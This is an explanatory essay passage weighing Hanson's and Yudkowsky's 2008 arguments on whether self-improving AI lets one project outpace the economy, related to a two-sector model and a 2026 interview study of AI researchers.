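Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about many of these questions in 2008. Hanson held that most innovation consists of many small improvements across the economy. Companies grow by inventing, but also by buying and copying what others have learned. An AI project would do the same, so he expected growth to speed up across much of the economy and did not expect one project to far outpace the rest.

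Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventions had left the inventors' brains unchanged, but an AI that improves its own thinking gets more from every later hour of thought. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, note that he defines an intelligence explosion by this return on cognitive investment. He also pointed to human evolution. Fairly little evolutionary change separates human brains from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans developed science, and our ancestors had no other species to trade discoveries with.

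In the two-sector model, Hanson's position amounts to an *a* below 1 and a large *b*, and Yudkowsky's to an *a* well above 1. Hanson's argument supports the view that outside ideas are essential, and Yudkowsky's that a field can produce the ideas it needs. The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker evidence than it looks, because humans with brains similar to ours took tens of thousands of years to develop science, and did so by accumulating knowledge in large societies.

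Language models have weakened Hanson's argument in one respect. An AI system no longer has to trade for much of the economy's published knowledge, because it learns that knowledge before it starts work. But new results, unwritten know-how and chips still come from many organizations. Anthropic's doubled pace does not show whether a company could speed up without these outside inputs, since Anthropic buys its chips and reads other people's papers.

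Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. The 25 had volunteered, out of 182 people invited, and those at the companies could see unpublished results but also had a stake in the technology. The gap between the leading company and its rivals would be better evidence than these opinions. If Hanson is right, ideas should spread fast enough to keep that gap small as research becomes automated, whereas Yudkowsky's view implies that it should widen with each generation of models.
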